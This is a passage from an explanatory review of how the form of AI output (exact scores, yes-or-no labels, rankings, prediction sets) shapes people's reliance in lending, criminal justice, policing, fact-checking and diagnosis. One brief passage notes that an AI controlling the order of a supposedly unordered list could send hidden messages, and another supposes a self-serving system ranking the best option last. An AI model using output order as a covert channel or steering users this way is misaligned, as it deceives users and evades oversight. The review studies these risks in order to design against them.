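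The participants believed the scores were genuine, so some of this movement was reasonable. But genuine scores did not improve people's decisions. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 225 people predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Those who saw no score were right in 54.2% of cases, and those who saw the real COMPAS score were right in 51.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right in 65.0% of cases. A written warning that the program might be biased against minorities made no clear difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports more success with warnings, in a simulated medical task with participants who were not medical experts.

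Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring in a way that does not require a number. Their participants predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class, with the help of an AI that answered only "pass" or "fail". In their model, a person combines three sets of odds:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\gamma} \times (\text{odds from own evidence})^{\alpha} \times (\text{odds from the AI's answer})^{\beta}.$$

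For a rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the AI's answer counts for too much. Suppose a teacher starts from even odds, and the student's file favours "fail" by three to one. The AI predicts "pass" and is right 70% of the time, which favours "pass" by seven to three. A rational teacher puts the chance of a pass at 44% and predicts "fail". If β is 2, the teacher treats the AI's answer as favouring "pass" by 49 to 9, puts the chance of a pass at 64%, and predicts "pass".

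In their first experiment, with 47 participants, Rastogi and colleagues reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of these false answers when they had 10 seconds for each student, and 67% when they had 25 seconds. This fits the theory that people adjust too little because adjusting takes effort.

The second experiment, with 479 participants, tested what happened when the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer. People who worked alone were right in 61.8% of these cases. People who saw the AI's "pass" or "fail" were right in only 37.5%, even though they had just as much time. Another group also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high", and was right in 43.8%. The slightly more detailed output reduced the harm from these wrong answers, but overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

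Some of this influence was rational. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but in the second experiment it was only 60% accurate. Anyone who believed the researchers had good reason to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues define reliance by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Under that definition, the false accuracy figure would be partly to blame.

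### Whether a label pulls less than a number

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, measured how far a label moves a numerical judgement. In one experiment, 260 people judged nine criminal cases in which the testimonies clearly pointed to innocence or guilt. A fictitious AI labelled the probability of guilt "high" or "low" and was wrong in three cases. About half the people rated the defendant's guilt from 0 to 100 before seeing the label, and the others rated it afterwards.

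| Testimonies point to | AI's wrong label | Average rating before seeing the label | Average rating after seeing the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | "High" | 18 | 28 |
| Guilt | "Low" | 80 | 71 |

The wrong labels moved judgements by about a tenth of the scale. In the COMPAS experiment, the two groups' ratings were about two points apart on a ten-point scale, also roughly a tenth of the scale in each direction. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but a label clearly can pull people's judgement without a number. Dreyfuss and Hoong's trial with loan specialists more directly compares exact scores with a yes or no.

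A label can also mislead people more than a number does, because they have to guess what it means. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) asked patients how likely they were to get constipation from a cholesterol drug. The true rate was 2.5%. Patients who read this figure estimated about 8% on average, while those who read that the side effect was "common", the term European guidelines recommended, estimated about 34%.

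RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia use to predict reoffending, sorts inmates into risk levels. Agudo and colleagues report that only about 18% of the inmates it classed as high risk reoffended. An official who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" therefore gives the label far too much weight, though it may still be accurate as a comparison if other inmates reoffend even less often. The system does not display the 18% figure, which would correct this mistake.

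### Risk levels that officials almost always accept

Staff who use RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Spain's police appear to disagree only slightly more often with VioGén, a system that rates risk in domestic violence cases. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and VioGén assigns the victim one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level helps determine whether she receives follow-up calls, regular patrols or round-the-clock protection.

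Officials said that police accept the risk level assigned by Spain's VioGén algorithm about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation. The figure may date from 2014. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) attributes the same percentage to research by Zurita Bayona from that year, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study.

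A high acceptance rate does not prove that officers defer to the system. Officers answer its questions themselves, and many of these call for judgement, such as whether the man is excessively jealous, so their own views can affect the result before they see it. They can also raise the level but not lower it, so they have to accept a level they think is too high. In RisCanvi, a second person must approve any change, so agreeing is easier. Eticas nevertheless concludes that the police treat VioGén's level as more than a recommendation, and cites research suggesting that they question it less when their workload grows.

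The label can also influence people who never saw the questionnaire. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as "negligible" after her husband punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing this rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. The Star also reports that 55 of 98 murdered women in a set of judicial reviews had been rated at negligible or low risk. The Interior Ministry objects that some of these murders took place more than a year after the first assessment, or involved a different partner.

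It is hard to tell whether VioGén has improved decisions overall. Government figures show that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007, but the system also introduced follow-up visits and closer cooperation between agencies. The lowest label was misleading in any case, since about 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk reported further harm. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new version of VioGén can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. This makes the output coarser but removes a label that could give false reassurance.

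Officials do not always follow a score so closely. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child-welfare hotline whose staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding the program required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family, which may matter more than whether the output is a number or a label.

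### How list positions steer attention

A ranked list influences people even when it contains no scores. *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) describes an eye-tracking study of college students searching the web. For some students, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Google's first ten results. These students looked through the results more carefully, but they still favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions were less relevant, and they found the right answer less often.

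Someone who wants to manipulate people can exploit the same tendency. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine that placed pages favourable to one candidate at the top. The researchers concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that many people did not notice the bias.

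A follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested ways to counter biased search rankings. A biased ranking increased support for the favoured candidate by 39.0% in relative terms, so a candidate who began with 50 supporters out of 100 would end with about 70. A warning about the bias reduced the increase to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. The increase disappeared only when the ranking alternated between pages favouring each candidate. Several of the experiments asked Americans about an Australian election, which they probably knew little about, so the effect may be smaller for candidates whom voters already know.

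An option's position in a list seems to influence choices mainly by directing attention. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Customers clicked more often on hotels near the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position had no effect on whether they booked it. If this holds for AI advice, removing a ranking mainly changes which options people examine. That could reduce a self-serving system's influence, but it would also make a good option harder to find in a long list.

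Social media experiments show that removing a ranking can have mixed effects. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

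A ranking may also continue to influence people after it is removed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off.

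Even an unordered list, such as a prediction set, has to appear on the screen in some order. Alphabetical order would always favour anaemia over tuberculosis in a list of possible diagnoses. Random order gives no option a consistent advantage, but each user still sees one option first.

Suppose people choose the first of four options 40% of the time, the second 30%, the third 20% and the fourth 10%. If an honest system ranks the best option first, 40% of people choose it. If a self-serving system ranks it last, 10% do. If the order is random, 25% do. Random order therefore improves decisions when the system is self-serving and makes them worse when it is honest and accurate.

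The shuffling also has to happen outside the AI. Four options can appear in 24 orders, so an AI that controls the order can use a supposedly unordered list to send any of 24 messages, compared with 16 for four yes-or-no answers.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation could let the AI give exact scores instead of coarse answers, but ask people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The AI's score could then not be their starting point, and they would still get all the information in it.

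Agudo and colleagues tested this in both of their experiments. In the smaller one, 150 people judged three criminal cases, and the AI's label was wrong in the last. Of the 74 people who judged before seeing the label, 49 initially got that case right. After all 74 saw the wrong label and confirmed or changed their judgement, only 32 were right. Of the 76 people who saw the label before making any judgement, 26 were right at the same step. This final difference between the groups could be due to chance.

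Few people accepted the wrong label, 10 in the group that judged first and 15 in the group that saw the label first. Another 32 and 35, respectively, chose "medium", which was also wrong but did not completely contradict the AI. The larger experiment gave a similar result, with 31% of those who judged first ending up with the right answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

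Other experiments have found that it can help people to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. In another, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Those who chose before seeing the AI's suggestion were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, although some still did.

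Judging first could also lead to under-reliance, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. They rarely changed their answer, even though they knew the computer was right 68% of the time. Judging first also takes longer. In Seville province, where police receive about 20 new domestic violence cases a day, a separate judgement for each case would use up time that VioGén is supposed to save.

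Most experiments on reliance have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In public services, however, the system usually gives its assessment first and an official then confirms or changes it. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much AI influences people at work.

Agudo and colleagues suggest a different division of labour, in which a person decides, the AI flags possible mistakes, and someone else settles any disagreements. A coarse message might be enough for the flag, since it would only need to show whether the AI's answer differed from the person's. But whoever settles the dispute would probably want the exact score, to tell a narrow disagreement from a serious one.

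## Yes-or-no answers compared with exact scores

Both numbers and labels can influence a loan officer's judgement, so the choice between them depends on which leads to better decisions. Two large experiments compared exact scores with coarser answers. In one, loan specialists made better decisions with a "yes" or "no" based on a well-chosen cutoff than with the exact score. In the other, fact-checkers did equally well with exact scores and a three-level signal.

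### How merging scores can correct a biased user

Dreyfuss and Hoong start with two pieces of evidence about a loan applicant, the officer's reading of the application and the AI's score. If the two are related only through their link to repayment, an ideal reasoner multiplies the prior odds by the odds from each, as in Rastogi and colleagues' model of anchoring.

Suppose half of all applicants repay, so the prior odds are even, and the application favours default by two to one. Suppose also that wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad. The officer should then approve only if the AI's odds of repayment reach two to one, a score of 66.7%. An officer with automation bias might square the AI's odds before combining them with the other evidence. This officer would approve at odds of only about 1.41 to one, a score of 58.6%.

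| AI's score | True chance of repayment | Biased officer's estimate | Ideal decision | Biased officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38% | 43% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 62% | 45% | 57% | Refuse | Approve |
| 70% | 54% | 73% | Approve | Approve |

The biased officer and the ideal reasoner disagree only about scores between 58.6% and 66.7%, a range Dreyfuss and Hoong call a disagreement region. A yes-or-no answer with a threshold at 66.7% removes this disagreement, because the officer can no longer tell an applicant at 62% from one at 20%.

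Suppose the AI's scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across all applicants. Among applicants whose applications favour default by two to one, those who get a "no" have a 20% chance of repaying and those who get a "yes" have a 71% chance. The biased officer estimates these chances at about 17% and 89%. Both estimates are too extreme, but each is on the correct side of 50%, so the officer decides as an ideal reasoner would with the exact score. The officer now approves 26% of these applicants instead of 33%. The coarse answer reduces the AI's influence and improves the decisions.

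Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a suitable threshold can do this for any degree of automation bias, as long as the designer knows the officer's own evidence. They assume that a higher score never lowers the officer's estimate, and that the estimate after a "yes" lies between the estimates the officer would have made from the individual scores that produce a "yes".

Under-reliance is harder to correct. An officer who takes the square root of the AI's odds would approve only from a score of 80%. With a threshold at 66.7%, the same officer puts applicants marked "yes" at about 55% and approves them, including those who score between 66.7% and 80%. An officer who takes the fourth root would approve only from 94%, and would put applicants marked "yes" at only 44%, so the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 85% to make a "yes" persuasive. This officer would still refuse some good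 applicants, but fewer than with the exact score. For both officers, the coarse answer improves decisions by increasing the AI's influence.

### When the designer doesn't know the user's evidence

If an application favours repayment by two to one, the officer should approve it at a score of 33.3% or higher, but if it favours default by two to one, only at 66.7% or higher. No single threshold suits both cases, and the program's designer rarely knows what an officer thought of a particular application.

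Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single threshold is usually close to the score at which someone who saw only the AI's score would approve, which is 50% in this example. Their result requires that a small change in the threshold has little effect on who follows the answer, and that the cases in which people follow it are similar to the cases in which they don't.

Even the best threshold can give the AI more influence and lead to more mistakes than the exact score. For example, when an application favours default by two to one, the officer who squares the AI's odds wrongly approves applicants with exact scores between 58.6% and 66.7%, about 7% of the group. With a threshold at 50%, the same officer approves everyone marked "yes", including those between 50% and 66.7%, who make up about 16% of the group. An ideal reasoner who saw only the "yes" would approve them too, because applicants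 in this group marked "yes" have a 60% chance of repaying on average.

This problem disappears if the officer's reading of the application adds nothing to the AI's score. An ideal reasoner would then approve any application scoring 50% or more, whatever it looked like, so one threshold would suit every case. An officer who still gave weight to the application would count the same evidence twice. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their trial around this situation, which they expect to become more common as AI systems gain access to more data.

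### The trial with loan specialists

In the autumn of 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong had 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, judge simplified versions of real loan applications. They had planned to recruit 300, according to the trial's registration, *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024).

After ten practice decisions, each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. The applications came from the lender Home Credit, whose records showed who had repaid on time. The AI had all the information the specialists saw. On top of a fixed fee, the specialists earned 10 cents for each correct approval or refusal, so their best strategy was to approve applicants with more than a 50% chance of repaying on time.

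| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Yes or no, threshold 30% | 68.8% |
| Yes or no, threshold 50% | 73.8% |
| Yes or no, threshold 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists were right 4 percentage points more often with a yes-or-no answer set at a 50% threshold than with the exact score, and 6 points more often than with no AI. With thresholds of 30% and 70%, they did about as well as with no AI, so the benefit depended on choosing the right threshold. They took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% threshold, about three seconds less than with the exact score.

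The advantage of yes-or-no answers over exact scores is less certain than their advantage over no AI. The advantage over exact scores shrank to 2.9 points when Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between the applications. Among specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, who made up about two thirds of the total, the adjusted advantage was 1.8 points and could be due to chance.

Specialists were more accurate with yes-or-no answers because they followed the AI more. With exact scores, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. A "yes" grouped an applicant at 51% with one at 100%, which made specialists more willing to approve the weaker applicant. The gain was largest for scores between 34% and 66%, where accuracy was 57.8% with the exact score and 66.3% with the yes-or-no answer. Specialists still overruled the AI fairly often; otherwise, their accuracy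 would have been closer to 82%.

The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so following it was always the best policy. Dreyfuss and Hoong say this left "no scope for automation bias". The trial therefore supports coarse answers as a remedy for under-reliance, but it did not test whether they protect people who trust an AI too much.

Differences between the specialists give some reason to doubt that yes-or-no answers would help people who give an AI more weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked everyone to estimate the chance that a bicycle was defective, once after a human inspector had flagged it and once after an equally accurate AI had. Specialists who gave the AI relatively little weight did 4.4 points better with a yes-or-no answer that used a 50% cutoff than with the exact score. The 36 who gave it more weight did 2.7 points worse, although that difference could be due to chance.

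Men gained 9.5 points from the yes-or-no answer at 50% compared with working alone, while women gained 2.6. Less experienced specialists also appeared to gain more than experienced ones, but that difference could be due to chance. When specialists could choose what to see, 69 chose the exact score, 45 chose a yes-or-no answer and 35 chose no AI.

### A fact-checking experiment that favoured exact scores

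In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure how often people are right after seeing each possible score, rather than modelling their biases. Participants in their experiment judged whether statements were true or false. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that a calibrated AI gives it a chance *x* of being true.

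Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends only on this probability, not on how the AI expresses it. If "likely true" covers statements with an average chance of 81%, people should do as well with that label as with "81%". Measuring *V* with exact scores is then enough to predict people's accuracy with any coarse output.

Merging scores cannot help if *V* is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the curve. For any two scores *x* and *y*, and any share λ of cases with score *x*,

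$$V(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)y) \le \lambda V(x) + (1-\lambda)V(y).$$

The left side is people's accuracy when they see only the average of the two scores, and the right side is their average accuracy when they see each score separately. In the first stage of the experiment, people's estimated accuracy was 73% at a score of 24% and 79% at a score of 81%, an average of 76%. If the AI merged equal numbers of these cases, people would see a score of about 52%, and their accuracy would be about 63%.

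An ideal reasoner with independent evidence always has a convex *V*, in line with Blackwell's theorem that such a reasoner never gains from a coarser message. For real people, *V* can be concave. If confident scores make people stop checking, hiding some of the AI's confidence could improve their decisions.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could search the web, but the AI could not. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But when the AI was completely uncertain, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its score was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

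People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 100% than when it was 50%. This difference was too small to make merging scores worthwhile, and the estimated *V* was approximately convex. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that showing the exact score would be best whenever a person made the decision.

The second stage tested this prediction. Another 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. In two of these, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people judged the rest.

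| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, with exact scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, without AI scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see exact scores for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see no scores for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

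The three-level signal divided the scores at 40% and 68%, and participants saw the average score for each level (24%, 57% or 81%). They were about as accurate with this signal as with the exact score, because the graph of *V* consists of roughly three straight sections, and merging scores within a straight section does not lower the average *V*. They also checked statements about as much as they did with exact scores.

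The predictions were close, but people did better without AI scores than predicted, probably because statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people.

Agarwal and colleagues also consider exaggerating the score to remedy under-reliance. For example, the AI could show "100%" whenever its real estimate was at least 75%. They predict an accuracy of 74.7% if people take these scores at face value, but only 73.3% once people learn to correct for the exaggeration, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated scores.

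The paper's August 2026 version uses the same *V* to estimate the effect of a stronger AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of the statements correctly with web search. If people made every decision with the help of its exact scores, their predicted accuracy is 83.0%, because they would still follow the AI too little. In the best arrangement, people would decide only 13.9% of cases, and accuracy would be 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given score from the newer model as they did to the same score from GPT-4o.

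### Why the two experiments disagree

An important difference is whether people had information that the AI lacked. The loan specialists had none, so any answer that led them to follow the AI more was likely to help. The fact-checkers could look things up, and they could use a precise score to tell when to trust their own findings over the AI's answer.

The fact-checking data support this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which signal would make people agree with the AI most often. It was a two-way signal that divided the scores at about 52%, close to the best threshold in the loan trial. The same people would therefore follow the AI more with a two-way signal but judge more statements correctly with the exact score. In the loan trial, the goals of agreement and accuracy coincided.

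The AI also had a bigger advantage over people in the loan trial, where it would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 67.8% for specialists working alone. In fact-checking, the AI was right 73.3% of the time and people working alone 68.9%, so people had less to gain from following it more closely.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the form of an answer affects people only through the probability it conveys. Because they showed every signal as a percentage, they could not have detected any extra influence from the word "yes". The loan specialists in the other study saw "yes" or "no", so the wording itself may have contributed to the improvement.

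The assumption behind *V* can also fail when a person and an AI have much the same information. Suppose their evidence is identical, and the AI shows "50%" for a group of statements. If the AI is uncertain about each one, the person is uncertain too and can only guess. If the AI is certain that half the statements are true and half are false, the person can tell which is which from their own evidence. The person's accuracy is then 100% instead of 50%, even though the AI shows the same number. Dreyfuss and Hoong's model allows for such overlap, but it can't be used to predict whether the best yes-or-no answer will beat the exact score, so they leave that question to experiments.

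### Confidence values that fit the user's own confidence

A calibrated score can also mislead people if it is accurate on average but not for the cases they find doubtful. Suppose a loan program shows only scores of 60% and 70%, equally often. The loan officer doubts half the applicants with each score and trusts the other half.

| AI's score | Share who repay, when the officer has doubts | Share who repay, when the officer trusts the applicant |
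|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 62% |
| 70% | 46% | 94% |

Both scores are calibrated, but among the applicants the officer doubts, a higher score means a lower chance of repayment. The best policy is to approve those at 60% and refuse those at 70%, which gives the right decision 56% of the time. Few officers would guess this, and one who did the reverse would be right 44% of the time. If both scores were replaced with a "yes", the officer would approve everyone and be right 52% of the time. The coarse answer would therefore prevent the worst mistake but not produce the best decisions.

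Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that even a rational person may struggle to find the best policy in situations like this. They propose aligning the AI's confidence values with people's own confidence, so that it makes sense to trust the AI more as its confidence rises. One way is to calibrate the scores separately for cases the person finds doubtful and cases the person finds clear. The program would then give different scores to some applicants who now share a score of 70%, which makes its output finer instead of coarser. It would also need the officer's own confidence as an input, for example by having the officer enter it before seeing the score.

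### Recommendations that people are afraid to overrule

An officer may follow an AI's recommendation even when they correctly believe it is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a person who loses more from a mistake if it went against the algorithm's advice. For instance, if a judge releases a defendant despite a recommendation to jail, and the defendant commits another crime, the judge may face extra criticism for having gone against the recommendation.

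In lending terms, suppose the bank gains *G* from a repaid loan and loses *L* on a default, and the officer also suffers a personal cost *B* for any mistake made against the program's advice. The lowest chance of repayment at which the officer approves is then

$$\frac{L+B}{G+L+B} \text{ after a "no"}, \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L}{G+L+B} \text{ after a "yes"}.$$

If *G*, *L* and *B* are equal, the bank wants the officer to approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but the officer requires 67% after a "no" and only 33% after a "yes". The officer therefore refuses an applicant with a correctly estimated 60% chance after a "no", and approves one with a 40% chance after a "yes". The recommendation influences decisions more than its evidence justifies, and makes them worse.

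The officer's estimates are already correct, so better information about the AI's accuracy would not solve this problem. The bank could blame officers less for overruling the program, or change how often the program gives each answer. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, a program should give a recommendation less often if people become more afraid to overrule it. For example, if officers rarely dare to overrule a "no", the program should reserve that answer for weaker applicants. A third answer, "don't know", can also help, because it gives the officer no recommendation to overrule.

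Giving an exact score instead of a recommendation might not remove the fear of criticism, because people may still read a recommendation into the score. A judge who releases a defendant with a high risk score could face the same criticism as one who goes against a recommendation to detain.

Neither experiment was designed to measure this effect. In the loan trial, specialists received a fixed fee and bonuses for accuracy, so overruling the AI carried no extra penalty. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, provide software that gives results such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong note that these results affect how easily a lender can resell a loan, so mortgage lenders, unlike the specialists in the trial, have a reason to follow them beyond the evidence they contain. Coarse answers might therefore increase reliance more in a real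 bank than they did in the trial.

### Who sets the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold can change many decisions without changing any scores. A developer who wants more loans approved can lower the threshold, even if the bank loses money as a result.

Dreyfuss and Hoong say their results would also hold if the designer and the officer had different aims, although the officer might then respond strategically. The method could therefore bring the officer's decisions closer to what the designer wants, whether or not that is good for the bank.

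Telling people the threshold partly protects them from a badly chosen one. The specialists in the trial knew the threshold and could look up how well the AI performed at it. They approved more of the applicants marked "yes" when the threshold was high, and refused more of those marked "no" when it was low. But they were still less accurate at thresholds of 30% and 70% than at 50%.

Letting users choose the threshold has problems too. When specialists could pick their own, many chose one above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this reflects the specialists' training, which emphasises finding clearly good applicants. The choice was a mistake under the trial's payment rule, but it could be right for a bank that loses more on a default than it earns from a repaid loan. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake matters, which accuracy figures don't measure.

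Dreyfuss and Hoong also propose personal thresholds, based on each specialist's past decisions and on characteristics such as demographics and measured biases. Under their model, 55% of specialists would keep a 50% threshold, 30% would move to a 70% threshold, and 15% would move to a 30% threshold. They predict this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but the trial did not test it. Two officers in the same bank could then see opposite answers about an applicant who scored 62%. A lender that wanted more business could use the same records to find the threshold at which each officer approved the most loans.

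## Unordered sets of options

When a question has more than two possible answers, an AI can give people a shortlist instead of a single recommendation. If the shortlist has no order or scores, people can't tell which option the system rates highest, so they aren't drawn to it as they would be to the top item of a ranked list. Experiments have found that such lists can make people more accurate. But in a large study that compared binding and optional lists, people did better with binding ones, which prevent them from choosing any option the system leaves out.

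### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction is a common method for building prediction sets. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, and it lets the designer choose how often the set may miss the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from patients' photographs. An image model gives each possible condition a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1 but are often poorly calibrated.

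Suppose the designer accepts an error rate of 10% and has 99 photographs that the model did not see in training, each with a known diagnosis. The method has three steps.

1. For each photograph, subtract the model's score for the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model considered the correct diagnosis unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. With *n* cases and an error rate of α, the cut-off is the result in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest result. Say it is 0.85.
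3. For a new patient, subtract each condition's score from 1 and keep every condition whose result is no higher than 0.85. These are the conditions that the model scores at 0.15 or more.

| Model's scores for a new patient | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Eczema 0.93, psoriasis 0.04, ringworm 0.03 | Eczema |
| Eczema 0.48, psoriasis 0.31, ringworm 0.12, melanoma 0.09 | Eczema, psoriasis |
| Eight conditions at 0.125 each | Empty |

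The method works because the new patient's correct diagnosis also has a result of this kind. If the patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that result is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct diagnosis is in the set. The 90% chance holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model usually produces larger sets.

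A prediction set is coarser than the full list of scores but can convey more than a single answer. With 16 possible answers, a system can give only 16 single answers but 65,535 non-empty sets. A larger set also usually indicates that the model is less certain.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many patients and many possible choices of the 99 photographs. For any particular choice, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. More photographs would reduce this difference.

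The 90% guarantee is an average across patients, so the set for a particular patient may be more or less likely than that to contain the right answer. If 80% of patients are easy to diagnose and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, while the sets for the other 20% contain it only 60% of the time, the average is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized". Designers can aim for 90% within chosen groups of patients, but this takes more data, and no method can guarantee 90% for every individual without assumptions about how the data arise.

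The guarantee can also fail if the population changes, for example if the clinic starts accepting photographs from a different kind of camera. Designers can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, or adjust the cut-off after recent mistakes. The first requires knowing something about what has changed, and the second requires finding out the correct diagnoses.

Basic conformal prediction also treats all omissions as equally bad. In the second row of the table, the set leaves out melanoma because its score is only 0.09. A doctor who saw that score might send the patient to a specialist, since missing a melanoma can be fatal. The coarse output reduces the system's influence but could make the doctor's decision worse.

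### Sets that vary in length

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial of unordered sets without scores for *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 50 people in each combination. People either worked alone, saw the AI's three most likely answers, or saw a conformal set. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. People who saw a set knew how often it contained the right answer and could choose an answer outside it.

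| | Objects in photographs | Emotions in Reddit comments | Types of name in Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the AI's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Average length of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Stated chance that the set was right | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| How often people chose from the three-answer set | 97% | 94% | 99% |
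| How often people chose from the conformal set | 95% | 92% | 99% |

In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-answer sets or on their own. In the emotions task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-answer sets. People were also more accurate with three-answer sets than on their own in two tasks, but in the photograph task the difference could be due to chance. Neither kind of set consistently saved time.

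Cresswell and colleagues suggest that conformal sets may have had an advantage because they were shorter on average and because they showed how uncertain the AI was. In a follow-up with 50 new people, the researchers lengthened the conformal sets in the emotions task from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. For sets of a given length, people did about as well as before, but fewer sets contained only one answer.

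The gains were largest for sets with a single answer, which reveal the AI's top choice. In the photograph task, the conformal sets averaged 1.68 answers, so if none were empty, at least 32% must have had only one. The trial therefore offers little evidence that hiding the top choice helps. It also had no group that saw only the AI's top choice, so it can't show whether a set is better than a single recommendation. An earlier study by Babbar and colleagues did compare the two, but Cresswell and colleagues object that its researchers hand-picked the images.

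People relied on conformal sets at a rate close to the stated chance that the sets were right, but relied slightly too much on three-answer sets. A close match on average does not show that people chose answers outside the set in the right cases. In the emotions and names tasks, people with conformal sets were still less accurate than the AI's top answer. In the photograph task they were more accurate than the AI's top answer overall, but less accurate than people working alone on some kinds of object that the AI often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries.

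Cresswell and colleagues departed from their registered plan by replacing a set of Twitter posts, many of which turned out to be in other languages, and by using a simpler statistical test.

### Making people choose from the set

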